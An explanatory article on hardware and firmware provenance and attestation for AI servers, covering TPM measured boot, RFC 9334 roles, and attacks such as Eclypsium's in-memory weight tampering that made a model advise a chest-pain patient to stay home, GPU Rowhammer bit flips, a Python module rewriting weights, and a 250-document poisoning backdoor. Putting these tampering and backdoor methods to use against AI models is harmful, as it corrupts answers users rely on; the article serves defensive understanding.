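# Provenance and attestation of the hardware and firmware behind AI systems

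## What an AI system runs on, and what attestation means

Hardware provenance is the history of a computing device: who made it, who handled it, what firmware it ran and what work it did. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls it beneath the operating system. Attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and state, which another party can check. Both ideas come from general computer security, where a company might want proof that a laptop or router is in an approved condition before letting it onto a network. They matter for AI because companies train and run models on machines in data centres that the models' users never see. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has only the provider's word for which chips computed the answer and what firmware they were running.

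### The layers of an AI server

The DGX B300, a server that the chip designer NVIDIA sells for training and running AI models, weighs 168 kilograms, draws 14.5 kilowatts and holds eight accelerators, according to NVIDIA's specification. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Each accelerator in the DGX B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory in the same package as the silicon dies that carry its circuits. While a model runs, this memory holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. "B300" is the chip type, or product variant, and thousands of physical chips share it.

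An accelerator also contains small processors that do no AI arithmetic. NVIDIA says little about them publicly, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out their roles on an earlier accelerator, the H100. They intercepted the traffic between the chip and its driver (the program through which the operating system controls it) and compared it with NVIDIA's patents. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which then sets up the chip and manages its resources. Another processor, SEC2, appears to do much of the security work and has sole access to a secret key that the factory burned into the silicon. The GPU System Processor's firmware normally ships with the driver, which loads it from the server's main memory at startup, so the state of an accelerator depends partly on the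 computer around it.

In the DGX B300, the eight accelerators share a tray with two switch chips, which carry data between the accelerators, and eight network cards, which can each move 800 gigabits a second to other servers. A separate motherboard holds the host, which has two Intel Xeon processors and 2 terabytes of memory. The host runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators. Two more network cards, with their own processors, connect the host to storage and management networks. There are more switches outside the case. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a design for clusters of the newer eight-GPU Rubin servers, uses one network for computation traffic and another with separate segments for storage, ordinary administration and emergency administration.

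Administrators handle emergencies through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board. It has its own network port and gives an administrator a remote keyboard, screen and disk. It can keep running when the rest of the server cannot. For example, a DGX B300 will not boot if fewer than three of its twelve power supplies work, and only the BMC is available. Anyone who gains control of the BMC can get into the server without going through its operating system.

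Nearly every part named so far has firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 separately versioned items for this server, including the firmware of the accelerators, network cards, power supplies and drives. Some of the parts come from Broadcom, Intel, Delta and Micron. Updating the motherboard's items one after another takes about an hour and 49 minutes. A statement that a server "runs approved firmware" therefore covers a whole set of versions and holds only until the next update.

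An operator can read these versions from the machine's own inventory, but the firmware being checked produces that inventory. NVIDIA's list of firmware changes for the server includes fixes for a management controller that reported the firmware inventory inaccurately and for network cards whose health status could stay at "OK" after they had dropped into recovery mode. Those were ordinary bugs, but an attacker who had replaced the firmware could produce the same false reports on purpose. Attestation is an attempt to get a report that such an attacker cannot forge.

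### Who handles the machine

Many organisations handle an accelerator before it does any work. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC, includes circuit design, fabrication, packaging, testing, assembly and embedded firmware in its taxonomy of the hardware. Different companies often do these jobs. NVIDIA supplies a baseboard with eight accelerators mounted on it, and server makers such as Supermicro build a machine around it with a choice of host processors. Distributors and resellers may hold the server next. A data-centre operator installs it, technicians swap failed parts, and a cloud company may rent it to the firm that owns the model. When the machine is retired, it may go to a second-hand buyer.

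In the same research, 78% of participants reported that their organisations had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, and the question covered data and software as well as hardware.

### Four different claims

When a buyer or a regulator asks whether an AI machine is what its owner says it is, the question may concern any of four claims:

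- the chip is genuine and of the stated type;
- it runs the stated firmware;
- it has the stated history of custody;
- it did the stated work.

Evidence for one of these does not necessarily establish the others. A genuine accelerator may run an old firmware version with a known security hole, or it may run current firmware but be stolen. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) gives the example of a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The manufacturer's certificate cannot show which laptops the company owns, because every laptop from that manufacturer has one.

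Resale shows the same gap. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, advises owners retiring a device to wipe their own keys but leave the manufacturer's identity key in place. The next owner can then use that key to confirm that the device is authentic, but not to learn where it has been. The paper also warns that if a thief moves the security chip from a real device into a counterfeit one, the counterfeit's attestation may become indistinguishable from the real device's.

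The claim about what work a device did is the furthest from what the device normally reports. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers an operator who must show that a particular audited model produced a particular output. A signed log from the operator's software is limited evidence, because someone could have swapped the model and left the logging intact. Measurements of the server's boot process don't show which model ran either, unless they include the model file, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this.

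Part of the confusion about attestation is that people define it differently. Fedorkow and colleagues define it broadly, to include supply-chain trust and device provenance. They observe that the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security specifications, typically limits it to the identity of the device, the integrity of the software it loaded at startup, and the match between its actual and intended configuration. NVIDIA describes attestation for its GPUs more narrowly still, as proof that the hardware is genuine and the firmware authentic, which doesn't cover who has had custody of the hardware or what work it does.

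The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article for cloud operators, includes custody in the hardware half of a checking policy, such as whether the device passed correctly through the supply chain and whether it is in the expected data centre. A chip can sign its serial number, but the signature does not show who unpacked the chip. Evidence of custody comes from records that the operator keeps, and the article acknowledges that customers have little visibility into them.

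### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Attestation uses a few standard cryptographic tools. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of firmware or settings, taken for comparison with an expected value. The expected value for an approved version is called the reference value, and the maker or another authority publishes it.

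The comparison fails if an attacker can build a malicious image with the same hash as the approved one. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend newer security chips that use SHA-256 because older ones support only SHA-1, for which researchers have learned to construct different files with the same hash.

A digital signature shows who produced a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can make a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

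The checker still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The maker's factory may sign the chip's certificate, a higher office of the company may sign the factory's certificate, and so on up to a root certificate, which the company signs for itself. The checker follows this certificate chain up to the root and must already hold an authentic copy of the root certificate. It can't rely on a copy supplied by the machine being tested, because an attacker could invent an entire chain, including the root.

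The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) distinguishes between endorsement and platform certificates. An outside body uses an endorsement certificate to vouch that a security chip is genuine, and a platform certificate to vouch that the machine contains a genuine chip with a trusted path to the code that takes the first measurement. Without the platform certificate, a verifier knows that a genuine chip signed the report but has much weaker evidence of which machine the report describes.

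A root of trust is a component whose correct behaviour everyone assumes and on which all later checks rest. According to the specification, such components "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable." A buyer can learn from a certificate who made the root of trust and which evaluation it passed, but not whether it is behaving properly today.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small piece of code in permanent memory loads a larger program, the bootloader, which then loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Malicious code that gets in at an early stage can control everything that loads after it. Engineers have two defences against this.

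Secure boot is a start-up process that blocks firmware without a valid signature. Measured boot lets any firmware load but records a hash of each piece as it loads, for later reporting. Under the Trusted Computing Group's stated philosophy, a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. Someone else then decides how to respond to the report.

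Secure boot and measured boot each cover a weakness of the other. Secure boot stops unsigned code immediately, but it still allows validly signed old firmware with a known flaw to start unless the maker has revoked that version. Measured boot reveals the old version through its hash, but the hash is useful only to a checker who has a list of good or bad values, and such lists are hard to keep complete. The specification therefore suggests recording both the hash and the signer's identity where a maker may need to revoke particular versions.

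The record of measurements must survive the arrival of malicious code, which by then may control the whole machine. Many servers keep it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with its own protected memory; NVIDIA's reference design for servers built on the B300 baseboard includes one. A TPM has between eight and twenty-four registers for measurements, and each register is just large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend it, which means that the TPM performs this calculation and stores the result in the same place:

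new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the two strings end to end before hashing them.

In a machine with two stages to measure, the register holds a fixed starting value, R₀, after a reset. The permanent startup code hashes the bootloader, giving m₁, extends the register to R₁ = H(R₀ || m₁), and only then runs the bootloader. The bootloader hashes the kernel, giving m₂, extends the register to R₂ = H(R₁ || m₂), and then runs the kernel. Anyone who has the reference values for the approved bootloader and kernel can calculate the expected value of R₂.

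Suppose an attacker has replaced the bootloader. The startup code hashes the altered version before running it, gets a different measurement m₁′, and leaves the register at R₁′ = H(R₀ || m₁′). The altered bootloader can then send the TPM any measurement. It can load a malicious kernel but submit m₂, the hash of the approved one. The register will then hold H(R₁′ || m₂), which differs from R₂ because it was computed from R₁′ instead of R₁. To make the register hold R₂, the attacker would need a string x for which H(R₁′ || x) = R₂, and no feasible search will find one if the hash function is sound. Sending several false measurements does not help, because the attacker faces the same problem with the last one.

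Resetting the register doesn't hide an altered bootloader either, provided that the designers have followed the rule that a reset must also return the machine to the permanent startup code. That code measures the altered bootloader again before running it. The register's value also depends on the order of events, so extending it with A and then B gives a different value from extending it with B and then A.

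In real machines, one register may combine dozens or thousands of measurements, and operating systems often load components in varying order, so there may be no single "correct" final value. The machine therefore keeps an event log outside the TPM, with one entry for each measurement. The log is unsigned, so a checker verifies it by running the formula over its entries and comparing the result with the register. If the two match, the log accurately lists what went into the TPM, and the checker can then judge each entry separately.

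The method has two limits. First, no earlier code measures the permanent startup code, so if an attacker corrupts it, none of the later values can be trusted. Second, the chain describes only what the machine loaded as it started. If an attacker later breaks into the running system through a flaw in a program already in memory, the boot measurements don't change. Fedorkow and colleagues set aside continuous checking of a running system as a separate and harder problem.

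### Who checks whom

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for the rest of the process. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as an informational architecture and not as a formal standard, so it defines roles and terms but leaves message formats to others. Its main roles apply to a rented AI server as follows.

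| Role | Task | Who might fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence: claims about its own identity and state, usually signed | The accelerator or the server |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against reference values and a policy, and issues a result | The customer's own software, or an outside service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | A company about to send its model weights to the server |
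| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's keys and its ability to measure and sign | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The chip maker or firmware supplier |

One organisation may fill several roles. NVIDIA, for example, makes the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and runs a verification service. A customer who uses all of these gains protection against a dishonest cloud operator but places a great deal of trust in NVIDIA.

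RFC 9334 describes two ways for evidence to reach a verifier. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result. A server with eight GPUs is what the RFC calls a composite device, and a valid report from one GPU doesn't cover the other seven or the host. Several parts may each produce evidence, and a lead attester may have to gather it and report on the layout of the whole server.

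The signature on a report stays valid indefinitely, so an attacker could save a good report, alter the firmware and present the old report later. The usual defence is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier generates and sends with each request. The device includes the nonce in the data it signs, and the verifier checks that the same number has come back. A saved report contains the wrong number and fails. A matching nonce proves that the device signed the report after the verifier asked, but the measurements inside may be much older, for example if the server last started months ago. Where such an exchange is impractical, RFC 9334 allows signed timestamps, which need a clock that the verifier can trust, or shared identifiers that a central distributor renews at intervals.

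Malware on the machine might also try to get the security chip to sign a fake report. TPMs guard against this with an attestation key that signs only data the TPM has composed or inspected. Every genuine report starts with a reserved value, and the TPM will not use this key to sign outside data that starts with that value.

Sokolov tested the whole sequence on a small scale in 2026, using a software emulation of a TPM and a simple program as the verifier. One register held a stand-in for the measurement of an AI model. The verifier accepted a valid report with a fresh nonce, flagged a mismatch when Sokolov changed the model's measurement, and rejected an old report replayed against a new nonce. Sokolov also included a hash of the AI agent's recorded result in the signed data, so a forged result presented with a valid report failed the check. The test shows that the steps of the protocol work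 together, but it is not evidence of how well real hardware resists attack, because the chip was emulated and the model file was a stand-in.

Attestation protects no one unless the relying party is ready to withhold something, such as the model weights or a decryption key, when a check fails. The Trusted Computing Group notes in its article on AI that a verifier has no effect on security if it only files attestations where nobody reads them.

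Some people who want assurance about AI hardware want makers, sellers and operators to keep records of manufacture and custody, since the chip itself cannot show who has handled it. Others want the device to prove its identity and firmware, so that customers do not have to rely on the operator's paperwork. A third group would check the computation itself, so that nobody has to trust the device. These groups disagree about whether anyone can tie device evidence to a particular model, whether that evidence is still reliable when the owner has physical access to the machine, and whether anyone can check the chip maker.

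## How hardware and firmware can change what a model does

A server receives a model's weights as numbers in a file. To answer a question, it copies them into memory, and its accelerators multiply them by other numbers billions of times. If one of those numbers changes in memory, or a chip gets a multiplication wrong, the answer may change even though the file on disk is still correct. Security researchers have caused such errors on purpose, by writing to the memory of a running server and by disturbing memory cells electrically, and AI companies have had them happen by accident.

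### Altering a model after it has loaded

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a study of how someone could tamper with the machines that run a model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the study as a demonstration made in partnership with NVIDIA. Eclypsium shared the findings exclusively with CNN, where Lyngaas (2026) reported them in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

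The study starts from a limit of the usual model check, in which an operator hashes the model file before loading it and compares the result with the expected value. This check can't detect changes made after loading, when a sufficiently privileged component can rewrite the weights in memory. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) reports that the study calls this an "integrity gap". The gap also covers adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model, and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions.

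Many layers of a system have enough privilege to control a running model. The study described in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices among them. It identifies the host, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

Eclypsium's researchers remotely changed a model's weights on an NVIDIA computing platform so that the model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second case, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that Eclypsium puts the time needed at under a minute and that the user sees nothing unusual.

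According to CNN's account, as retold by Kalaycı (2026) in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, the attacker needs access to the server's management controller or to a data processing unit (DPU), and certain security settings have to be off. A DPU is a network card with its own processor, and a DGX B300 has two. DPUs can read and write a server's main memory without going through the host's processor. This makes them fast, but someone who controls the card may be able to change code and data anywhere in memory. To prevent this, servers have a unit that limits each device to the parts of memory it needs, but the operator has to turn it on and configure it properly.

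An NVIDIA spokesperson said that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this path, 何 reports. Eclypsium replied that these protections depend on how well they are configured. The two positions are compatible. The disagreement is about how many operators have the settings right, and two altered answers on one platform are not enough to settle it. Two outside hardware-security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request, and both thought them credible.

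The study also makes claims that it does not demonstrate. Eclypsium warns that a subtle change could bias a coding model towards unsafe software components or weaker checks of security certificates. It also says that the method would work on other makers' hardware, and that states such as China, Russia and the United States could use it against chosen users. These claims are plausible if the basic method works, but the two demonstrations did not involve generated code or another maker's machine.

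Eclypsium sells a platform that monitors the integrity of GPUs, servers and management controllers in AI data centres, so it gains if customers worry about this layer. NVIDIA announced its own security platform at around the same time. These interests don't make the demonstration wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to what the researchers did than to their view of how common the danger is.

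### Flaws in the management controller

Eclypsium's attack assumes that someone has already got into the DPU or the management controller. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* provides some evidence of how hard it is to get into the controller. The company's offensive security team took apart a firmware package that many data-centre servers use, working from a copy of the firmware without source code. The team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine of them.

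Some of the flaws were elementary. The controller took slightly longer to reject a username whose first letters were right, so an outsider could work out valid names from the timing. It encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys next to them. One bug let an attacker run code during a login attempt without a valid password, and the firmware lacked several protections that modern systems normally have against such bugs.

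From the controller, the team used the remote keyboard and screen to change how the server started, and gained full control of its operating system without a username or password. Secure Boot was off on this machine, but the team showed that turning it on would not necessarily have helped. The controller could write to the flash chip that stores the server's start-up settings, and the team disabled Secure Boot by changing those settings. NVIDIA says it "tested and confirmed" this step.

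American Megatrends, which supplies the firmware, patched the flaws after NVIDIA reported them. Its firmware is widely used beyond NVIDIA's products, and each server owner still had to install the fix. A patch also doesn't remove malicious firmware that an attacker installed earlier, unless the update process actually replaces it.

The study is about servers in general and didn't test a language model. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* argues that a backdoor in the management controller of a DGX server could control all the software on the machine, including its models, their training data and their results. NVIDIA's experiment supports the claim about controlling the machine's software, since the team reached the host from the controller. Eclypsium later demonstrated an example of control over models, training data or results.

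### Flipping bits in GPU memory

In another line of research, the attacker only has to run a program on the same graphics card as the victim and needs no access to the controller or the operating system.

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. If a program reads one row over and over, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip a bit before the next refresh. Researchers demonstrated this effect, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago, but graphics memory is harder to attack because it responds more slowly and refreshes more often.

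*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first successful Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6, a type of memory common on workstation cards. Researchers at the University of Toronto worked out how the card arranges its memory in banks and rows, then used its many parallel threads to read the memory fast enough to flip bits. They targeted the weights of machine-learning models, and in one case a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% (Osborne, *AI's hidden attack surface*, 2026). An image classifier with 1,000 categories would score 0.1% by guessing at random.

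It may seem odd that one bit can matter so much in a model with millions of weights. The reason lies in how computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F, and for all but the extreme values of E the number is

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

The weight 0.5 has sign 0, fraction 0 and exponent 14 (01110 in binary), because 2^(14 − 15) = 2^(−1) = 0.5. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 11110, which is 30, and changes the weight to 2^(30 − 15) = 2^15 = 32,768.

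The same flip adds 16 to the exponent of almost any weight between −1 and 1, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Suppose the model multiplies a weight of 0.5 by an input of 0.2 and adds the result to several hundred similar products. The flip raises the weight's contribution to the sum from 0.1 to 6,553.6, so the other products hardly matter. The next layer receives the distorted sum, and the error spreads from there.

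Most bit flips do far less. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, a difference too small to notice. The effect also depends on the number format. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format that AI developers often use, the exponent has eight bits, and flipping the top one turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. A weight stored as an 8-bit integer can move by at most 128 of its 256 steps, so one flip is less likely to wreck the model. An attacker who can flip only a few bits therefore needs to hit the right bit of a suitable weight.

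Four more attacks on graphics memory had followed by September 2026. *GPUThor* (2026), the latest, compares the others. GPUBreach used bit flips to change the tables that record which program may use which part of the GPU's memory, and then gained control of the wider system. This is more serious than a broken model, because an attacker with that control can read or change anything. GDDRHammer attacked the victim row from both sides and produced 34 times as many flips as GPUHammer, while GeForge produced about 1.1 times as many. All of them still produced only tens of flips per memory bank, far fewer than attacks on ordinary computer memory do.

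At those rates, error-correcting code (ECC) was a sufficient defence. ECC memory stores a few extra check bits with each block of data. The usual kind can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but may miss three or more. The early attacks rarely flipped two bits in the same block, so ECC repaired the damage. It reduces available memory and speed somewhat, and the owner of a workstation card such as the A6000 has to switch it on. NVIDIA had spent a year recommending ECC as the defence against GPU Rowhammer, according to *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026).

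*GPUThor* weakened the case for that advice. It varied how often each row was read instead of reading all rows at the same rate, which produced many more flips. Tests on four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, produced 387 double-bit flips, which ECC detects but cannot correct, and two triple-bit flips, which ECC misses. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) also reports that the attack gained root access, the highest level of control, on the host computer of an A6000.

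Given these numbers, how badly ECC has failed is somewhat debatable. ECC detects double flips, and a detected error usually stops the program and is logged, so an attacker can use a double flip to crash someone else's work but not to change a model's answers unnoticed. That requires flips that ECC misses, and the memory caught almost 200 others for each one it missed. Kaspersky's *GPUThor* describes the bypass as possible "in theory". An operator who watches the error logs should have plenty of warning.

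The choice of cards limits how far the results apply to large AI systems. All four cards use GDDR6, whereas the H100 and B300 use high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor. That memory has a different physical layout and its own error correction, so bit-flip rates for one type can't be used to estimate rates for the other. The attacks also require the attacker and the victim to share a card. This happens when a cloud company splits a GPU between customers, but a company that rents whole servers doesn't share its accelerators with other customers.

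### Faults that nobody intended

Chips also malfunction without any attacker. The worst kind of malfunction for AI is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result and raises no error. Causes include manufacturing defects and ageing. An affected chip may pass its factory tests and then get certain calculations wrong only at a particular temperature or voltage.

Large training runs are especially exposed to faulty chips. In a common arrangement, thousands of accelerators each work on a different share of the training data and calculate how the weights should change. They then average their results, and each accelerator applies the average to its own copy of the model, so one faulty chip can put an error into every copy.

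Google's 2023 technical report on its Gemini models said the company expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected stops during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed six of those stops to silent data corruption, 148 to faulty GPUs and 17 to the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. The six include only the cases of silent data corruption that Meta noticed. In a 2025 article on the reliability of its AI hardware, Meta estimated that roughly one device in a thousand has a fault that causes silent data corruption.

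The effect of such a fault on the finished model is harder to determine, because no one normally trains the same model on both healthy and faulty machines. Ma, Pei and colleagues did something close to this in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), using servers that a cloud provider's automatic tests had removed from service. They ran the same training steps on a healthy server and an unhealthy one, with software that gives identical results on sound hardware, so any difference had to come from the fault. They compared individual calculations, single weight updates and longer periods of training.

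The errors varied widely between servers. Most were small in any single calculation or update, but over time they could lead the model to different final weights. On some servers they also caused sudden jumps in the training loss, which measures how badly the model is predicting. Engineers can see from such a jump that something is wrong, but they get no such warning if the weights drift while the loss looks normal. The resulting model could be slightly worse than it should be or merely different. The experiment used only machines that the provider's tests had caught, so it can't show what the uncaught ones do.

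Attestation would not have helped here, because a defective accelerator is still genuine hardware with the right firmware, and its signed report would pass every check. Repeating the computation on another machine would reveal the fault, but would require considerable extra computation.

Faults in the software that fits a model to a particular chip can be just as hard to detect. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, complained that its answers had got worse. In an account published that September, Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping bugs. The company runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. One bug was a routing error that sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. In its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two bugs involved the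 TPUs.

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. Language models write one token, or piece of text, at a time, after giving each possible next token a probability. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, so a user who asked a question in English might get a few Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, or an obvious mistake in code.

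The third bug was in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the TPU. To save time, a TPU can use a fast approximate method to pick out the most probable tokens, and under some conditions the compiled version returned completely wrong ones. Whether this happened depended on how many requests the chip was processing together, what had run before, and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. A workaround for a related problem had masked the bug without Anthropic realising. In that problem, parts of the calculation ran in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, and the most probable token could be dropped when the two produced different top tokens. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround once they believed they had fixed the cause of that problem, which exposed the compiler bug. They eventually switched to an exact method, which is slower.

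Anthropic had not changed the weights, so a hash of the model file would have matched throughout, yet users on one type of chip got worse answers than users on another. The company's tests didn't clearly show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The fault was in the compiler, which is software, so even a perfect report of each TPU's firmware would not have revealed it. A record of the platform and compiler version that produced each answer would have been more useful, because engineers could have used it to sort the complaints by machine.

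### Would an attacker bother?

Accidents happen without an attacker, but for deliberate attacks there is a good case for worrying about other things before firmware.

Someone who controls a server's management controller and can switch off its memory protections has many simpler options, such as replacing the model file, editing the system prompt or installing a malicious program. Geller notes that Eclypsium itself considers the host the easiest target. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) show how little an attacker needs once inside the host. Without exploiting any firmware flaw, they used a malicious module in Python, the language most AI software runs in, to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupt its answers. They adapted their method from Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which researchers developed to change individual facts in a language model. The two work for Stealthium,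 which sells detection of this kind of tampering, so they too have an interest, but their experiment is still evidence against the firmware-first view.

An attacker may be able to change what a model does without entering the data centre. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data could create a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, making them write gibberish when they saw a trigger phrase. Anyone can put documents on the web, but they cannot be sure that a developer will train on them.

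Checks on the model file cannot detect a change made in memory. People who worry about firmware cite this as one advantage that firmware attacks have over other routes, but Stojaczyk and Tinoco's Python module has it too. The limits of file checks are therefore a reason to monitor running models, wherever the attack comes from.

Persistence is a better argument for worrying about firmware. An administrator who suspects a break-in will normally wipe the disks and reinstall the operating system, which would remove a malicious Python module but leave the management controller's firmware unchanged. Eclypsium tested this in 2019 on a server rented from IBM's cloud. It changed one harmless bit in the controller's firmware, added a user account, returned the server, and later rented the same machine again. IBM's cleaning process had deleted the account but left the altered firmware in place. A malicious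 customer could have used this to keep access to the server after someone else rented it. IBM responded by rewriting the firmware of every controller between customers.

Rewriting the firmware helps only if the controller accepts the new version. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found malware that attackers had put in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard servers. It wiped the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates while falsely reporting to the administrator that they had succeeded. The case had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that attackers have used this technique in practice. A hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuit, would survive even a successful update.

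Finally, an attack on firmware can reach more models than an attack on training data or a model file. A poisoned training set affects the models trained on it, and a doctored file affects one model, but whoever controls a server's firmware has access to every model the server will ever run. Several makers use the same firmware, so one flaw may expose servers in many data centres.

How useful access to a server is depends on what the attacker wants. Copying weights or crashing jobs works in much the same way for any model, but changing a particular answer requires knowing which weights to alter, and these differ between models and between updates. To repeat Eclypsium's Taiwan demonstration on a later model, an attacker would have to find the right weights again, but would already have access to the server.

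## The case for recording manufacture, custody and use

When engineers find that a batch of accelerators miscalculates, or that a firmware version has a security hole, the affected machines can be found only if someone recorded which batch each chip came from and which firmware each machine runs. An investigator looking for a diverted server likewise needs to know who had it last. On this view, provenance is primarily record-keeping, and signatures make the records harder to forge.

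Buyers typically accept a device's history without checking it, according to *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For example, Intel acknowledged in July 2024 that a manufacturing fault had let metal inside some of its desktop processors oxidise. It didn't publish a list of the affected batches at the time, so owners could not easily tell whether their processors were affected.

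Records would also help with the silent data corruption that Meta and Google have seen in their clusters. Once engineers have found several chips that miscalculate, they can use the records to check whether those chips came from the same production lot and, if so, test the rest of that lot first. They would still have to find the first bad chips another way, because a record can't reveal that a chip miscalculates.

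Records can also help people answer questions that nobody had thought of when the records were made. Governments sometimes add companies to their lists of banned suppliers. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) notes that a supplier's statement of compliance is useful only for the date it was made. A buyer with a list of the parts and their makers can check it against each new version of the rules.

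### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a structured list of a product's components, with their makers and versions. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has a framework for these lists, which a task force of officials and companies wrote so that suppliers would describe hardware consistently. The lists can be nested, so a server's list might include a baseboard that has its own list of accelerators and switch chips.

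For a chip, the framework has fields for the supplier, the factory that fabricated it, the company that assembled and tested it, the locations of all three, and a date or lot code. Another field gives the hardware or firmware version "as shipped from the supplier". This is a weakness for AI servers because their owners update the firmware repeatedly. The framework covers the moment of sale, and CISA leaves suppliers and buyers to work out how to keep the list current. The framework also does not record where the firmware came from. One field has "hash" in its name, but CISA's example is an ordinary part identification number, not a measurement of firmware.

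The framework is voluntary, and its list of fields doesn't include a signature. CISA lists customers' rights to a bill of materials from their suppliers as an open question. A buyer who does get one may have only an unsigned document from the company selling the product.

AMD, which designs processors and accelerators, offers customers a bill of materials signed by AMD. A customer scans a product's barcode or enters the chip's serial number to receive it. It includes the production lot, the wafer (the disc of silicon from which the factory cut the chip), the chip's position on that wafer and the factory's location. A second service checks a bill of materials that the customer already has against AMD's data.

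AMD gives overproduction as one reason for the service, since a factory could make more chips than the designer ordered and sell the extras itself. If AMD keeps a record of every chip it ordered, an extra chip won't match any entry unless the seller copies the number of a recorded chip. AMD's data cover the chip from the hand-off of the design to the finished silicon, but not what happens to it afterwards. The service starts with individual chips, and AMD plans to extend it to larger assemblies.

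### Tying the record to the machine

Someone can attach a correct record to the wrong machine. The Trusted Computing Group's platform certificates are meant to prevent this. The maker or reseller lists a machine's components, often with their serial numbers, ties the list to the identity of the machine's TPM, and signs the result. The buyer then runs a program that inventories the actual parts and compares them with the certificate.

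NIST tested this with laptops and servers from Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel, among others. In the project that Diamond and colleagues describe, the manufacturer creates the signed list, the buyer checks it on delivery, and the buyer's software keeps checking the machine while it is in use. A changed drive or memory module would appear as a mismatch. Seagate contributed hard drives that could also prove their identity and the state of their firmware. The test didn't include an accelerator, although the signed list could include one like any other part.

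Platform certificates suit resold hardware better than a manufacturer's identity certificate does. IETF's *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), an early draft of a standard for network equipment, notes that the identity certificate establishes a device's provenance only as it left the factory. It suggests platform certificates for longer supply chains, where a reseller may change the device before delivering it.

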